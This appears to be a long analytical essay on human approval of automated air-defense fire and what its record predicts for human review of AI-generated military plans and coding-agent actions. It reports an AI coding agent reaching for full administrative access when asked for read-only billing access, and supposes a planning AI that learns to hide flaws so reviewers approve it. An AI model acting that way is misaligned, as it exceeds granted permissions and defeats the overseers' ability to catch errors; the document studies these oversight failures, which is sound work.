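The phrase "human in the loop" does not appear in the directive, though officials often describe it as a requirement of US policy. Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, calls that requirement a myth and writes that the phrase was left out intentionally. The exception he gives is nuclear weapons, for which a 2022 policy review promised to keep a human in the loop for decisions by the president.

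Horowitz's main example is Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that the Navy has carried on its ships since 1980 for defense at very short range. A sailor normally controls it directly. If more threats arrive than a person can follow, the operator can switch it to automatic mode, as Horowitz says crews have done in the Red Sea. He sees human judgment at two points, when a commander authorizes the ship to use the system and when the operator switches it to automatic mode. He would stop describing human control in terms of loops, because the term implies continuous oversight that even ordinary guided weapons do not get.

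Horowitz is right about the text but too generous in saying that Phalanx has been used safely for decades. During the 1991 Gulf War, the Phalanx on the frigate USS Jarrett fired at a cloud of decoy material released by the battleship USS Missouri, and several rounds hit the Missouri. In 1996 a Phalanx on a Japanese destroyer shot down an American A-6 towing a practice target. The crew ejected and survived. The gun fired at the wrong object both times, though two such accidents in 45 years is a good record for a gun that fires so quickly.

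In the F/A-18 shootdown, commanders had sent the Patriot batteries to stop missiles, and somebody had put them in automatic mode for that purpose. By Horowitz's reasoning, people had exercised judgment over the use of force, although nobody decided to fire at White's aircraft. His standard makes it clear that people are responsible for a shot, but it does not ensure that anyone has looked at the track.

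Horowitz would answer that other parts of the directive deal with that risk, since it requires realistic testing and obliges the services to certify that operators have been trained to exercise judgment. These rules are useful, but they resemble the ones the Army already had in 2006, when its test crews fell short of the required standard and officials still pressed for a conditional release of the software. Horowitz thinks the existing reviews are enough for ship and base defenses. Hawley's account of the 2006 test is a reason to doubt that, although the test took place six years before the directive.

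### What changed in 2025 and 2026

The 2023 text was still in force when Horowitz wrote in May 2025, and Deveraux treated it as current in January 2026. In early June 2026, a presidential memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days, until early September, to update its policy on autonomy in weapons, according to *El Pentágono ve un papel más amplio para la IA*, the Argentine outlet Formosa Deportiva's version of a Bloomberg story. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the deadline or whether the exemption for urgent defense will change.

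The US military's targeting doctrine, a separate document that sets out general procedures for deciding what to attack, had already moved toward less human approval in an April 2026 revision. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, which also carries the Bloomberg report, quotes the new text as expecting a move from systems in which a person starts an action to ones "where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". For a weapon, that would be a move from in the loop to on the loop. The doctrine suggests that the speed of future wars may require fully autonomous systems, but also warns of serious moral and legal dilemmas. A Pentagon official responded to the story by saying that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. That may be true of how the Pentagon currently uses its AI tools, but it is not true of Phalanx in automatic mode,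 and the directive does not require it.

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a narrower order on September 28, 2026, to get counter-drone weapons to units faster without changing the rules on firing. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports that the services may not repeat a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates new risk, and that lawyers should finish a weapon review within ten days of receiving the information they need. Commanders must weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the weapon.

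Reusing another unit's safety review saves time and is sensible where conditions are the same. But an air defense system's surroundings matter as much as its hardware. A classification rule that works well at a test range with three drones in the air might misclassify aircraft near a busy airport, so the safety of reusing a review depends largely on whether reviewers count a new airspace as a material change.

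Many countries besides the United States have these weapons. In a 2015 working paper, Scharre and Horowitz counted at least 30 countries with defenses that can select and engage targets under human supervision. In a 2017 survey, Vincent Boulanin and Maaike Verbruggen of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute counted 89 countries with automatic air defense systems. Their category was broader, so the difference does not mean that the number tripled in two years.

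### A five-second minimum

In April 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group in Washington, proposed that Congress pass a law giving a person at least five seconds to decide before an autonomous system fires at a target that might contain people. Commanders could waive the rule when a mission required it, but would have to notify Congress. The law would not cover defensive systems for which any delay is unacceptable.

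The group argues that people need at least about three seconds to form even a minimal understanding of a situation, and that extra time brings large gains until about seven. Five seconds is therefore near the bottom of the useful range. One of the group's main sources is a laboratory study of how long people in automated cars need to take in the traffic around them. That task is different because a driver can see that the object ahead is a truck, while an operator looking at a radar track may need information that is not on the screen, which five more seconds of looking will not supply.

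Some air defense engagements would leave time for a five-second wait. In the earlier example of a falling Scud, the crew has nearly nine seconds to decide, so the minimum fits if the crew fires only one interceptor. Against the missile that flies at 900 m/s close to the sea, the crew would be eight seconds late even if it decided instantly, and waiting five more seconds would let the missile come another 4.5 km closer. The exclusion makes sense for the sea-skimming missile.

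The exclusion would probably also have covered the 2003 Patriot engagement, the case in which a pause might have helped most, because Patriot was defending against a ballistic missile. The tactical director wanted to make the launchers ready and then take another look. If the system had announced that it was about to fire and waited five seconds, he might have realized what his order had done. He might still have let it fire, but the pause would have given him the second look he expected.

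The pause would not have saved the Tornado's crew. By the RAF's estimate, the Patriot crew had about a minute, already twelve times the proposed minimum, though Americans for Responsible Innovation relies on Hawley's shorter estimate. The group says that operators need training, displays that explain the machine's recommendation, and commanders who expect them to question it, as well as time.

### The talks in Geneva

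International rules would have to come from a much slower process under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Governments have discussed autonomous weapons there for more than a decade. The treaty's 128 member states decide by consensus, so a single country can block a new rule.

The convention's Seventh Review Conference ended in Geneva early on November 21, 2026, without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. According to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026), the members gave a group of government experts two years to draw up an instrument and recommend whether it should be legally binding. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a binding instrument finished by the end of 2026. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement"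 and said a binding treaty was still possible.

Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, citing Reuters, reports that about 100 countries favored binding rules fairly soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposed approach. A month earlier, 163 states had backed a UN General Assembly committee resolution calling for negotiations. According to News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026), the experts had also agreed on elements of a possible instrument before the conference but had left open whether it would be binding.

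Even the stricter proposals might change little for air defense. The International Committee of the Red Cross wants to ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that directly target people, and to restrict the rest. Systems that fire at missiles and aircraft would mostly be restricted rather than banned. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, also wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that people cannot meaningfully control. Whether that would include Patriot depends on what counts as control. Horowitz writes that the US government has consistently opposed the phrase "meaningful human control" because it implies more supervision than many existing guided weapons receive.

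### Whether air defense lowered the standard

In their 2021 study *Meaning-less Human Control*, international relations scholars Ingvild Bode and Tom Watts argue that air defense has already shaped what governments accept as human control. Each new automated feature was reasonable in its setting and took over a little more of the work. Over several decades, the operator's job shrank to confirming what the machine had decided. This came to look normal because armed forces everywhere worked this way, without anyone having to adopt a treaty or announce a principle.

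Bode and Watts argue that human control is meaningful only if the operator understands how the system selects targets, knows what is happening around the engagement, and can examine the machine's output instead of deferring to it. The Patriot crews of 2003 fell short on all three conditions. They did not know how broad the missile criteria were, the battery that shot down the Tornado had no data link, and the Army's training had discouraged doubt.

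The usual reply is that there is no time for an alternative. Deveraux calls the rapid response to an incoming missile a "generally accepted battlefield necessity" and treats it as teamwork between people and machines, separate from autonomous weapons. This argument is hard to rebut for a missile that appears 20 seconds before impact.

Bode and Watts can accept all of this, because their main worry is that the practice spreads to weapons that do not face the same deadline. Their opponents provide some evidence of that. Deveraux cites missile defense, mines and weapons that hunt important targets as three historical precedents for letting machines take on part of the decision to kill, then applies the same framework to future weapons. Horowitz moves from Phalanx to a missile that would use AI to recognize enemy aircraft after launch, and then to uncrewed jets that would attack enemy bombers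 on their own. He argues for each step on its merits, and may be right about some of them. But uncrewed jets sent to look for bombers do not face the deadline that an incoming missile imposes on a ship, because the side that sends them chooses when to start.

The two sides therefore disagree most about engagements in which people had time to decide, or would have had time with better information. Several recent shootdowns were of this kind.

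### Flight 752

Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 took off from Tehran's main airport on the morning of January 8, 2020. A few hours earlier, Iran had fired ballistic missiles at bases in Iraq that housed American troops, and its air defenses were expecting retaliation. Iran had not closed its airspace, and several other airliners had left that morning. Two missiles from a short-range Tor battery of the Revolutionary Guards hit the Boeing 737, killing all 176 people on board.

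Iran's civil aviation authority published its final report in March 2021. It found that the crew had moved the launcher during the night and had not realigned it correctly, which left its bearings wrong by 107 degrees. An airliner climbing away from the airport therefore seemed to be flying toward Tehran from the southwest. The operator tried to report the target, but the message did not reach the command center. The unit's procedure required him to hold fire if he received no answer, but he fired, and fired again about 30 seconds later.

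The head of the Guards' aerospace force said within days of the shootdown that the operator had ten seconds to decide. The investigators' timeline shows about 45 seconds between detection and launch, including roughly 20 seconds after the operator tried to report the target. The argument that there is too little time for approval does not fit this case well, because an airliner in a slow climb leaves time for a second call and the rules already required someone else's consent.

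The case does not fit Bode and Watts's argument neatly either. In the Iranian account, the operator made the decision himself rather than approving one the machine had made, and he overrode the people who were supposed to control him. He did lack their second condition, knowledge of the situation around him. The system reported the wrong direction without any sign of an error, and because he was cut off from everyone else, he had no other direction to compare it with. The label and the display had misled the Vincennes crew in much the same way 32 years earlier, and in both cases a person approved the shot.

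Iran investigated its own shootdown, and its report left much unexplained, including why a misaligned unit was on alert beside a busy airport. Because many of the victims had ties to Canada, a Canadian government forensic team also reviewed the available evidence, and it reported in June 2021. The team found no evidence that the shootdown was planned, but it held Iran's senior authorities responsible for the conditions that led to it, above all the decision to leave the airspace open. Closing the airspace would have meant cancelling flights for a few hours, but the operator would not have had an airliner to identify.

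### The Red Sea

In October 2023 the Houthis, who control much of Yemen, began launching drones and missiles across the Red Sea, and American destroyers started shooting them down. In February 2024, Vice Admiral Brad Cooper told CBS News that a captain had 9 to 15 seconds to decide on an incoming ballistic missile, which is close to the figure for the falling Scud in the earlier example.

The Navy keeps its doctrine settings secret, so the public record does not show how many of these shots a person approved one at a time. A person has little time to approve a shot at the shortest ranges. On January 30, 2024, the destroyer USS Gravely used its Phalanx gun against a Houthi cruise missile that had come within about a mile, according to US officials. At 300 m/s, a missile covers a nautical mile in about six seconds, so a five-second pause would have used up nearly all the time left.

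These engagements are the best recent support for the speed reply. No Houthi missile or drone is known to have hit an American warship during a campaign in which ships fired hundreds of times. Bode and Watts's concern also has less force at a range of a mile, since almost nothing harmless flies low and fast at a destroyer from that close.

Drones are slower and harder to classify as friendly or hostile. In late February 2024 the German frigate Hessen fired two missiles at a drone that it could not identify. Germany's defense ministry later confirmed that the ship had first asked allied forces whether the drone was theirs, and that none had claimed it. The drone was American, and it survived only because both missiles malfunctioned. The crew had time to check, but the answer they got was wrong. Waiting longer would have helped only if the drone's operator had told the ships below that it was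 theirs.

### The Gettysburg

On December 22, 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an F/A-18 from the Harry S. Truman, the aircraft carrier it was escorting in the Red Sea. Both aviators ejected and survived. The cruiser also fired at a second F/A-18 and narrowly missed. American ships and aircraft had been dealing with Houthi drones and missiles earlier that night, and the cruiser's crew mistook the returning jets for anti-ship cruise missiles.

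The Navy released its investigation in December 2025. Investigators concluded that the captain's decision to fire was wrong, given all the information available to him. They found that he had a poor grasp of the situation and that the team in his combat information center could not help him regain it. They cited too little training with the rest of the carrier's group and problems with the equipment meant to help the crew tell friends from enemies.

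A person approved this shot, as on the Vincennes, and the investigators judged it as his decision. By the directive's standard, people exercised judgment at the command level and again at the moment of firing. By Bode and Watts's conditions, control had already failed, because nobody in the room knew enough about who was in the air. Both descriptions are accurate, but they imply different fixes for the Navy. The Navy's findings are mostly about the crew's knowledge and give little reason to think a different rule on approval would have helped.

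Labeling a track a missile also affects how much time an officer thinks he has. In an illustrative case, a track appears 10 nautical miles away. A cruise missile at 500 knots would arrive in 72 seconds, and a jet that has slowed to 250 knots would take 144. An officer who accepts the missile label will plan for the shorter time, even though the track's speed is evidence against the label. The crew that shot down the Tornado was under the same pressure. When an officer says afterwards that there was no time, he may be right about the threat he believed he faced but wrong about the time the actual aircraft allowed.

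This weakens the argument from speed in the cases that end badly. Speed justifies automatic or near-instant fire at real missiles. But crews shoot down friendly jets because they think the jets are missiles, and the same mistake makes immediate fire seem justified. A check that takes a few seconds, such as comparing a track's speed with its label or asking the carrier which of its aircraft are returning, would be safe for most of the tracks that turn out to be friendly. Against a real missile at short range, it can be fatal, and the officer does not know in advance which one he has.

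### Losses since the Gettysburg

Three days after the Gettysburg fired, an Azerbaijan Airlines jet on its way to Grozny in southern Russia crashed in Kazakhstan, killing 38 of the 67 people on board. In October 2025 President Vladimir Putin acknowledged that Russian air defense missiles had exploded near the aircraft and said Ukrainian drones had been in the area. He did not say who had authorized the launch or how long they had to decide.

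The next known loss of American aircraft to friendly air defenses came in the war with Iran. In March 2026 US Central Command said that Kuwaiti air defenses had mistakenly shot down three American F-15E fighters during an Iranian attack with aircraft, missiles and drones. All six crew members ejected safely. The statement, issued on the first day, did not specify the type of weapon, its mode, or whether a person had approved each shot. The loss of three aircraft in one incident could mean that one crew misread the situation for several minutes, or that a system repeatedly misidentified the aircraft in the same way. Until an inquiry reports the cause, the case is evidence that friendly fire still happens, but not about the role of human approval.

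## 2023 to 2026: what the record predicts for people who approve AI plans

Air commanders approve plans as well as shots. A plan for an airstrike specifies the aircraft, weapons, route and support. The US military calls a proposed plan a course of action, and staff officers normally write several for a commander to choose from. In 2025 the US Air Force began testing AI tools that write them. In plan review, people still have to examine a proposed course of action before anyone acts on it, and they can refuse it.

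The history of Aegis and Patriot gives reason to expect human review of AI plans to fail in particular ways. It is an imperfect guide because most plans allow more time for review than an incoming missile does, and a plan is harder to judge than a radar track.

### The Air Force's planning experiments

The Air Force calls the series the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). Software teams from companies and the Air Force watch battle managers, the people who direct aircraft in a fight, work without AI. The teams then have about two weeks to build tools for part of the job, and the Air Force compares results with and without the tools in a simulated conflict. In May 2026 it linked several tools in a larger version called MASH.

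| Experiment | Task | Without AI | With AI | Share of AI plans that were usable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 1, 2025 | Mixed problems, such as strikes and refueling | Baseline | Decisions seven times faster, three times as many valid solutions | Errors about as common as people's |
| DASH 2, summer 2025 | Matching weapons to targets | 3 plans in about 16 minutes | 10 plans in about 8 seconds | Disputed; 70% for one tool |
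| DASH 3, September 2025 | Plans that combine air, sea, space and cyber forces | About 19 minutes, 48% usable | Under a minute | 97% for the best tool |
| MASH, May 2026 | Identifying objects, matching weapons and writing plans, in one chain | One tasking in 50 to 60 minutes | Five or six taskings in the same time | Not given |

The figures for the first experiment come from Breaking Defense's *AI Transformational Model accelerates battle staff decision-making 'seven-fold' in Air Force experiment*. American and Canadian staff went through one scenario without AI and then a similar one with it, so some of the gain may have come from practice.

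Air Force officials disagreed about the quality of the plans in DASH 2. *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, written by Henley for the host wing's public affairs office, reported that the software was as accurate as people. Days later Major General Robert Claude, who worked on the series, told reporters that some of the software's plans would not have worked. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) reported that the errors were subtle. In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, Claude gave the example of a weapon with an infrared sensor that the software chose without allowing for cloud. A reviewer who checked only the aircraft, the target and the size of the warhead would have approved the plan.

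The best result, from DASH 3, needs several qualifications. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the team, gave most of them in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026). The organizers deliberately put the crews under stress and gave them unfamiliar problems to solve in an hour. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The company behind the best tool had also reworked the briefing documents and spreadsheets so that its software could process them. None of the six companies' tools was ready for operational use, and writing courses of action is only one of 13 steps in the Air Force's model for producing a plan that people can carry out.

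DASH 3 was also a poor test of the error Claude had described. Henley explains in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that the simulation could not fully include weather, so organizers manually announced effects such as airfield closures. The 97% is therefore weak evidence of whether a tool would still send an infrared weapon into cloud.

The Air Force evaluated the plans that people and machines produced. Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* describes a 2026 experiment in which software from the Air Force Research Laboratory assessed the runs as they happened, and the laboratory's human performance specialists analyzed the crews. These checks are useful for choosing a tool. But even if 97% of plans are usable, somebody has to find the three bad ones in every hundred, and the checks don't measure how often a battle manager under pressure would notice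 a bad plan, or how long that would take.

### Five predictions

Each prediction below comes from one episode in the history of air defense. The last column gives a result that would count against it.

| Prediction | Episode | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers keep the power to refuse but adopt the machine's label | The Tornado, 2003 | Reviewers catch most planted errors |
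| When time runs out, the preset default decides | The Vincennes, 1988 | Hurried reviewers choose the same way whatever the default is |
| A late checkpoint fails if the reviewer misreads what approval triggers | The F/A-18, 2003 | Reviewers can correctly say what will happen when they approve |
| Automation adopted for the fastest cases spreads to slower ones | Patriot after 1991 | Organizations keep it for urgent cases |
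| After a failure, authority moves upward until speed makes that unworkable | Patriot after 2003 | Senior people keep up with the volume of requests |

The DASH experiments were not designed to test any of these. The most detailed evidence comes from AI coding agents, which write software and run commands on a developer's computer. Many of them ask the user for permission before running a command, so the user is in the loop. Millions of these approvals have been recorded, though the approvers were not at war and usually had no deadline.

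### Whether reviewers adopt the machine's label

The AI company Anthropic tested human approval of actions by its coding agent, Claude Code (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026). In a test environment, 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks, knowing they were being evaluated but not what for. Partway through each session, one ordinary permission request changed into a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. An automatic checker, itself an AI model, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

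Testers also blocked a smaller share of the dangerous commands as sessions went on, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. We would expect this decline from automation bias.

Anthropic published these figures to justify replacing human approval with its own checker, so it had a commercial reason to favor them. The testers had none of their own code or data at risk, and developers protecting a real project might check more carefully. Anthropic also does not describe a time limit, so the study shows how repetition affects reviewers, not how haste does. Still, 13.6% is so low that even a group that caught three times as many dangerous commands would have approved most of them.

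The testers may also have failed for a different reason than the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado. The crew sent an IFF query before believing the label, while some testers may have clicked without reading. Approval gave no protection in either case, but a better display might help a crew like that one and would do little for testers who don't read it.

Anthropic's counts can also show how much protection human approval adds to an automated check. Testers refused about 15% of the dangerous commands that the checker caught (137 of 937), but only about 5% of those it missed (6 of 116). Requiring approval from both would have stopped 943 of the 1,053 dangerous commands instead of 937, a gain of about half a percentage point. Because people and machines can miss the same dangers, an organization that assumes two checks fail independently will overestimate its protection, as the Patriot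 command center did when two batteries reported the same false missile.

Claude Code can present a plan for approval before it begins work, and users reject 39% of these plans, compared with 3% of permission requests. This is the best evidence against the prediction, because a plan is closer to what DASH crews review. Developers see far fewer plans than individual commands, and can compare a plan with what they asked for. But they may reject a plan because they prefer another approach, not because they have found an error. Nobody inserted bad plans as a test, so the figure does not show how many bad plans users approve.

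Public code repositories give weaker evidence of how much people check. Amplifying, which tracks the output of coding agents, followed changes proposed by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, for eight weeks in the summer of 2026. Developers accepted an estimated 87.5% of them. Only 2.9% of the accepted changes had a review recorded on GitHub, the site that hosted the code. Many developers work alone or read the code on their own machines, so the share of accepted changes that someone read may be much higher.

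Some DASH participants did more than accept the AI's plans. First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen told Henley that some of them were "about 80% solutions" that gave her something to build on, and that this increased her trust. That trust could be a reasonable response to good plans or the start of the process that wore down Anthropic's testers, and a two-week event is too short to tell which. People can also trust a machine too little. The War Zone describes an earlier military test in which a fighter pilot switched off an AI assistant before it could help because he was convinced it would endanger him.

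The prediction holds well for small approvals requested in large numbers, but it is doubtful for plans that arrive one at a time. It may become more accurate for plans if the tools make them as common as permission requests.

### When the reviewer runs out of time

On the Vincennes, the airliner started with a hostile label because it came from Iran, and nobody disproved the label in time. In plan review, the top-ranked option could become the default in the same way. Two of the tools in DASH 2 each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, roughly 300 for each problem. *How the US Air Force Is Building AI Into Battle Management* (Collins, 2026) reports that they also ranked their recommendations by the situation and the commander's intent. A person with an hour to review all 20 problems would have three minutes for each, or 0.6 seconds for each option. In practice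 the reviewer would look at the top few and approve the first unless something was visibly wrong with it.

Neither the DASH accounts nor Claude Code's permission requests test the prediction. The DASH accounts do not report how often crews chose the top-ranked option, or whether they did so more often when rushed. Claude Code's requests have no time limit, because the agent waits for an answer.

A future DASH could easily include a fair test. The organizers could rank a plan with a known flaw first in some runs and fifth in others, and give crews either two minutes or ten. At the deadline, an unanswered plan could lapse for half of the crews and go ahead for the other half. This would compare approval with veto, which Olson and Sarter's pilot experiment did not do.

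### What an approval sets off

The officer who ordered launchers to "ready" in 2003 did not realize that batteries in automatic mode would fire as a result. Users of coding agents have many chances to make the same kind of mistake. A user who is tired of permission requests can write a rule that lets the agent run certain commands without asking. Anthropic found that by June 2026 nearly half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written such a rule. About 5% of active users allowed every command. Another 43% allowed the agent to run a programming language such as Python, which is almost the same in practice, because a Python program can delete files or send data as easily as a direct command.

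Some of these users knew what they were allowing, but others may have thought they had approved only a few scripts. Anthropic did not ask them, so its figures show that people often approve more than the wording suggests, but not that they misunderstand what they approve.

The machine can also do more than the person asked. In one case inside Anthropic, someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing records. Claude tried to use a role with full administrative control of the account, and the automatic checker stopped it. A person who looked only for the billing access would have missed the administrative control, just as the pilots who found the new runway in the flight computer missed the deleted altitude limits.

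Military planning tools could create this problem as the Air Force connects them. In MASH, tools from different companies identified objects, matched weapons to them and wrote courses of action, and a program called an orchestrator passed data from one tool to the next. An officer who approves the result of one step might think she is sending it to colleagues for review, when the software will use it in the next step. There is no sign that this happened in MASH, where the tools only made recommendations in a simulation. The experiments did not test whether battle managers could say what their approval would start.

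### How automatic approval spreads

Patriot's automatic mode went from a tool for missile attacks to a habit in about a decade, while Anthropic's went from an option to a default in less than five months. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) introduced it in March as a research preview on one subscription plan. By July, it was available to all Claude Code users. In August, Anthropic made it the default on individual and team plans, and in October the company announced that auto mode would become the default in most of its other apps on those plans.

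This fits the prediction only in part, because the Army adopted automatic fire to meet a deadline, while Anthropic's main reason for automatic mode was user fatigue. Users were approving 97% of requests, and a quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips the requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* had earlier reported a 93% approval rate. The software company Gusto told Anthropic that it adopted automatic mode because permission fatigue was pushing its engineers toward turning off the checks.

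Automatic approval may also have been an improvement for many of these users, since even a modest checker can do better than a person who approves 97% of the time. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, Anthropic found serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in automatic mode. However, an AI model did the grading, and users chose their own modes, so people with riskier work may have kept manual approval.

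The similarity to Patriot is strongest in the written advice, which Patriot's crews set aside in 1991. Anthropic wrote in an earlier post that automatic mode was no "drop-in replacement" for careful review of high-stakes infrastructure, and in its August post it still advised users to review such changes themselves. It did not report how many users do so. Anthropic has set a stricter rule for some actions, such as sending secrets outside the company, which the checker is supposed never to approve.

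Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code* summarizes an Anthropic study of millions of interactions. Experienced users approved fewer individual steps, and some let the agent work for more than 40 minutes, but they also interrupted it more often. They were on the loop and apparently still paying attention, which is better than Hawley would expect of people in that position. Unlike Patriot crews, they had chosen the task and knew what a good result looked like.

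The Air Force's tools handled single functions in 2025 and a chain of three in 2026, but battle managers still decide what to do with the output. The prediction would come true for military planning if commanders began letting routine plans go ahead without review because the tool had done well on urgent ones. The experiments are too early to show that.

### Moving the decision upward

After the 2003 shootdowns, the Air Force stopped letting the batteries decide whether to fire. Neither the DASH accounts nor the coding data include a serious failure that led an organization to move approvals to more senior people, so they don't test this prediction either.

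Claude Code does something similar on a small scale. If the automatic checker blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, the agent goes back to asking the user. This returns authority to a person when something seems wrong, and the person can keep it without trouble because they supervise only one agent, or a few.

Captain Adam Sochia, a battle manager in MASH, said in DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026) that his team normally needed 50 minutes to an hour for one tasking and completed five or six in that time with the AI tool. Suppose ten such teams work under one general, who must approve every plan because of a rule adopted after an accident. AI would raise the number of plans from about ten an hour to 50 or 60, cutting the general's time for each from six minutes to about one. The general's staff could sort the plans first, but then the staff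 would be making much of the decision. The approval rule would go from slow to unworkable, and commanders would be under pressure to drop it or to approve plans without reading them.

### Haste as a choice

A ship cannot ask a missile to wait. Most AI plans can wait, at least for a few minutes. The organizers of DASH 3 set the one-hour limit themselves, and told Breaking Defense that they wanted crews to feel pressure. In a real operation the deadline might be the moment when a target moves or a tanker runs short of fuel. Up to that deadline, the time for review depends mostly on how many plans the staff decide to produce:

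*review time per plan = (time until the deadline − time to write the plans) / number of plans*

| Use of one hour | Time to write | Review time per plan |
|---|---|---|
| People write one plan | 19 minutes | 41 minutes |
| AI writes one plan | 1 minute | 59 minutes |
| AI writes six plans, one after another | 6 minutes | 9 minutes |

If the staff still want one plan, the machine gives the reviewer 18 extra minutes. If they want six, each gets less than a quarter of the review time that a human plan would have had. The comparison also overstates the AI plan's advantage, because people who spend 19 minutes writing a plan learn its assumptions as they write. A reviewer who starts with a finished plan has to work them out. Cummings and Guerlain saw this problem in letting a computer choose a missile before a person had considered the evidence.

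Horowitz and colleagues made a similar argument about nuclear weapons in 2019. They thought good automation could give leaders more time in a crisis, but that states afraid of losing their ability to retaliate would be more willing to accept risky automation. So the same tool can lengthen or shorten a decision, depending on how much its owner fears falling behind. For a software company, the pressure is mostly commercial. Anthropic advertises that teams using automatic mode complete about 25% more code changes, though early adopters may have been more productive anyway.

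A commander can have good reasons to choose speed. If six enemy launchers are about to fire, six decent plans may save more lives than one thoroughly checked plan. A staff may also have little freedom to wait if it is under attack or its opponent plans faster. But if a staff uses its spare time to produce more plans, it cannot later blame a lack of time for not reading them.

A tool that produces more plans can also produce more bad ones, even if it makes errors less often than the people it helps. If a staff writes one plan an hour and 10% are bad, it produces a bad plan every ten hours on average. If a tool gives the staff six plans an hour and only 3% are bad, it gets a bad plan about every five and a half hours. It also gets about six times as many good plans, which may well be worth the risk if the reviewers can find the bad ones.

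### Plans that can be undone

A crew can destroy an interceptor in flight for only a few seconds after launch, but people can reverse many plans for much longer. A commander can recall a bomber on its way to a target, and a developer can restore the previous version of a program. In such cases the first approval does not have to be perfect, as long as somebody reviews the plan again while it can still be reversed.

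The scale Anthropic used to grade harm is a reasonable way to sort actions by this standard. A change that the user can fully reverse on his own computer, such as overwriting a temporary file, is at the bottom. Deleting records from a working database is near the top, and leaking a company's entire source code is at the very top because a leak can't be undone. Review matters most for the actions at the top, and time spent on the others takes attention away from them.

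A second check helps only if the person doing it treats the question as still open. The officer who checks a strike shortly before weapons release may assume that the plan is sound because a general approved it an hour earlier. If the general also relied on the officer's later check, both have approved the plan without reviewing it.

Some parts of a plan also become irreversible before anything appears to have happened. A recalled bomber may already have shown the enemy its route. If a software test sends data to an outside service, deleting the test a minute later doesn't take the data back.

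### A plan is harder to check than a track

The Patriot crews of 2003 could have caught at least some errors by comparing a tracked object's speed with its label. Errors in a plan are harder to catch because no single number reveals them. A plan rests on many assumptions about fuel, timing, weather, weapons and other people's movements, and one wrong assumption can be enough to ruin it.

If a plan depends on 30 independent assumptions, each 99% likely to be right, all 30 will be right only 74% of the time. A reviewer who spends 20 seconds on each assumption needs ten minutes, about as long as a MASH team took for a whole tasking with the tool. Errors also compound when tools are linked. If each of three tools is right 97% of the time and any error ruins the result, the chain is right about 91% of the time. A chain of 13 such steps would be right about 67% of the time.

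Some errors are hard to notice because checking for them means doing the work again. *Responsibly Pursuing Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI) for the War Fight*, published by the US Army War College, reports that a generative AI tool the military tried could not reason reliably about geography. This made it a poor choice for calculating movement tables, which set out when units will pass each point on a route. A wrong table looks the same as a correct one until someone measures the distances. The article adds that the program that paid for the tool could not also pay its maker to fix the problem. Similarly, the Army left Patriot's training faults uncorrected after the 2006 test.

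Plans do have an advantage over tracks, because people can divide the work of checking them. One officer can check fuel while another checks the weather, and ordinary software can reject any plan that sends an infrared weapon through cloud. This would leave the reviewer with the questions that need judgment, such as whether the commander would want this target attacked at all. Henley reports that in DASH 2, one adjustment to an algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70% to more than 90%, which suggests that such fixes can help a lot.

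### A machine that learns what people approve

An enemy could distort the Patriot radar's picture with jamming or decoys, but the radar did not change its picture to make a crew more likely to fire. An AI system that learns from people's reactions could start presenting information in ways that make approval more likely, without any intention to deceive, if its developers train it toward results that people accept.

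Suppose that out of 100 plans, 80 are sound, ten have an obvious flaw and ten have a hidden one. Reviewers reject the ten with obvious flaws and approve the other 90, of which ten are bad. The developers then train the tool to write more plans like the approved ones. It stops producing obvious flaws, but there are still eight sound plans for every one with a hidden flaw. Reviewers now approve all 100 plans, and about 11 are bad, the same share of approved plans as before. Because reviewers no longer reject any plans, everyone involved has reason to think the tool has become reliable.

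This is hypothetical, and the DASH accounts contain no report that anybody trained the tools on approvals. Developers of coding agents do guard against a related problem. OpenAI writes that an agent optimized to finish the user's task is under pressure to treat a request for approval as "just another obstacle to overcome." It therefore leaves decisions on risky actions to a separate model with the narrower job of judging them. Anthropic also hides the agent's explanations from its checker so that a persuasive one cannot get a dangerous command approved.

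The same precaution is harder to take with a human reviewer, who usually needs an explanation to understand a plan. A fluent explanation may make a bad plan look better, and a reviewer with two minutes may read only the explanation. The TADMUS display for Navy officers listed evidence against the current judgment as well as for it. An explanation written by the AI planner itself may leave out evidence against its plan, and the reviewer cannot tell from the explanation alone.

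### What would make review real

Organizations can measure how much time people need to review a plan. The five-second minimum that Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed for autonomous weapons applies one figure to very different tasks. The Air Force could instead mix plans with known flaws into a DASH run and record how many the crews catch in two, five and ten minutes. Anthropic's study used the same basic method with a single planted command. If crews catch 30% in two minutes and 85% in ten, a commander who allows two minutes would know to expect them to miss 70% of the flawed plans instead of 15%. A team that needs ten minutes per plan can review six an hour, and any plans beyond that will go unreviewed.

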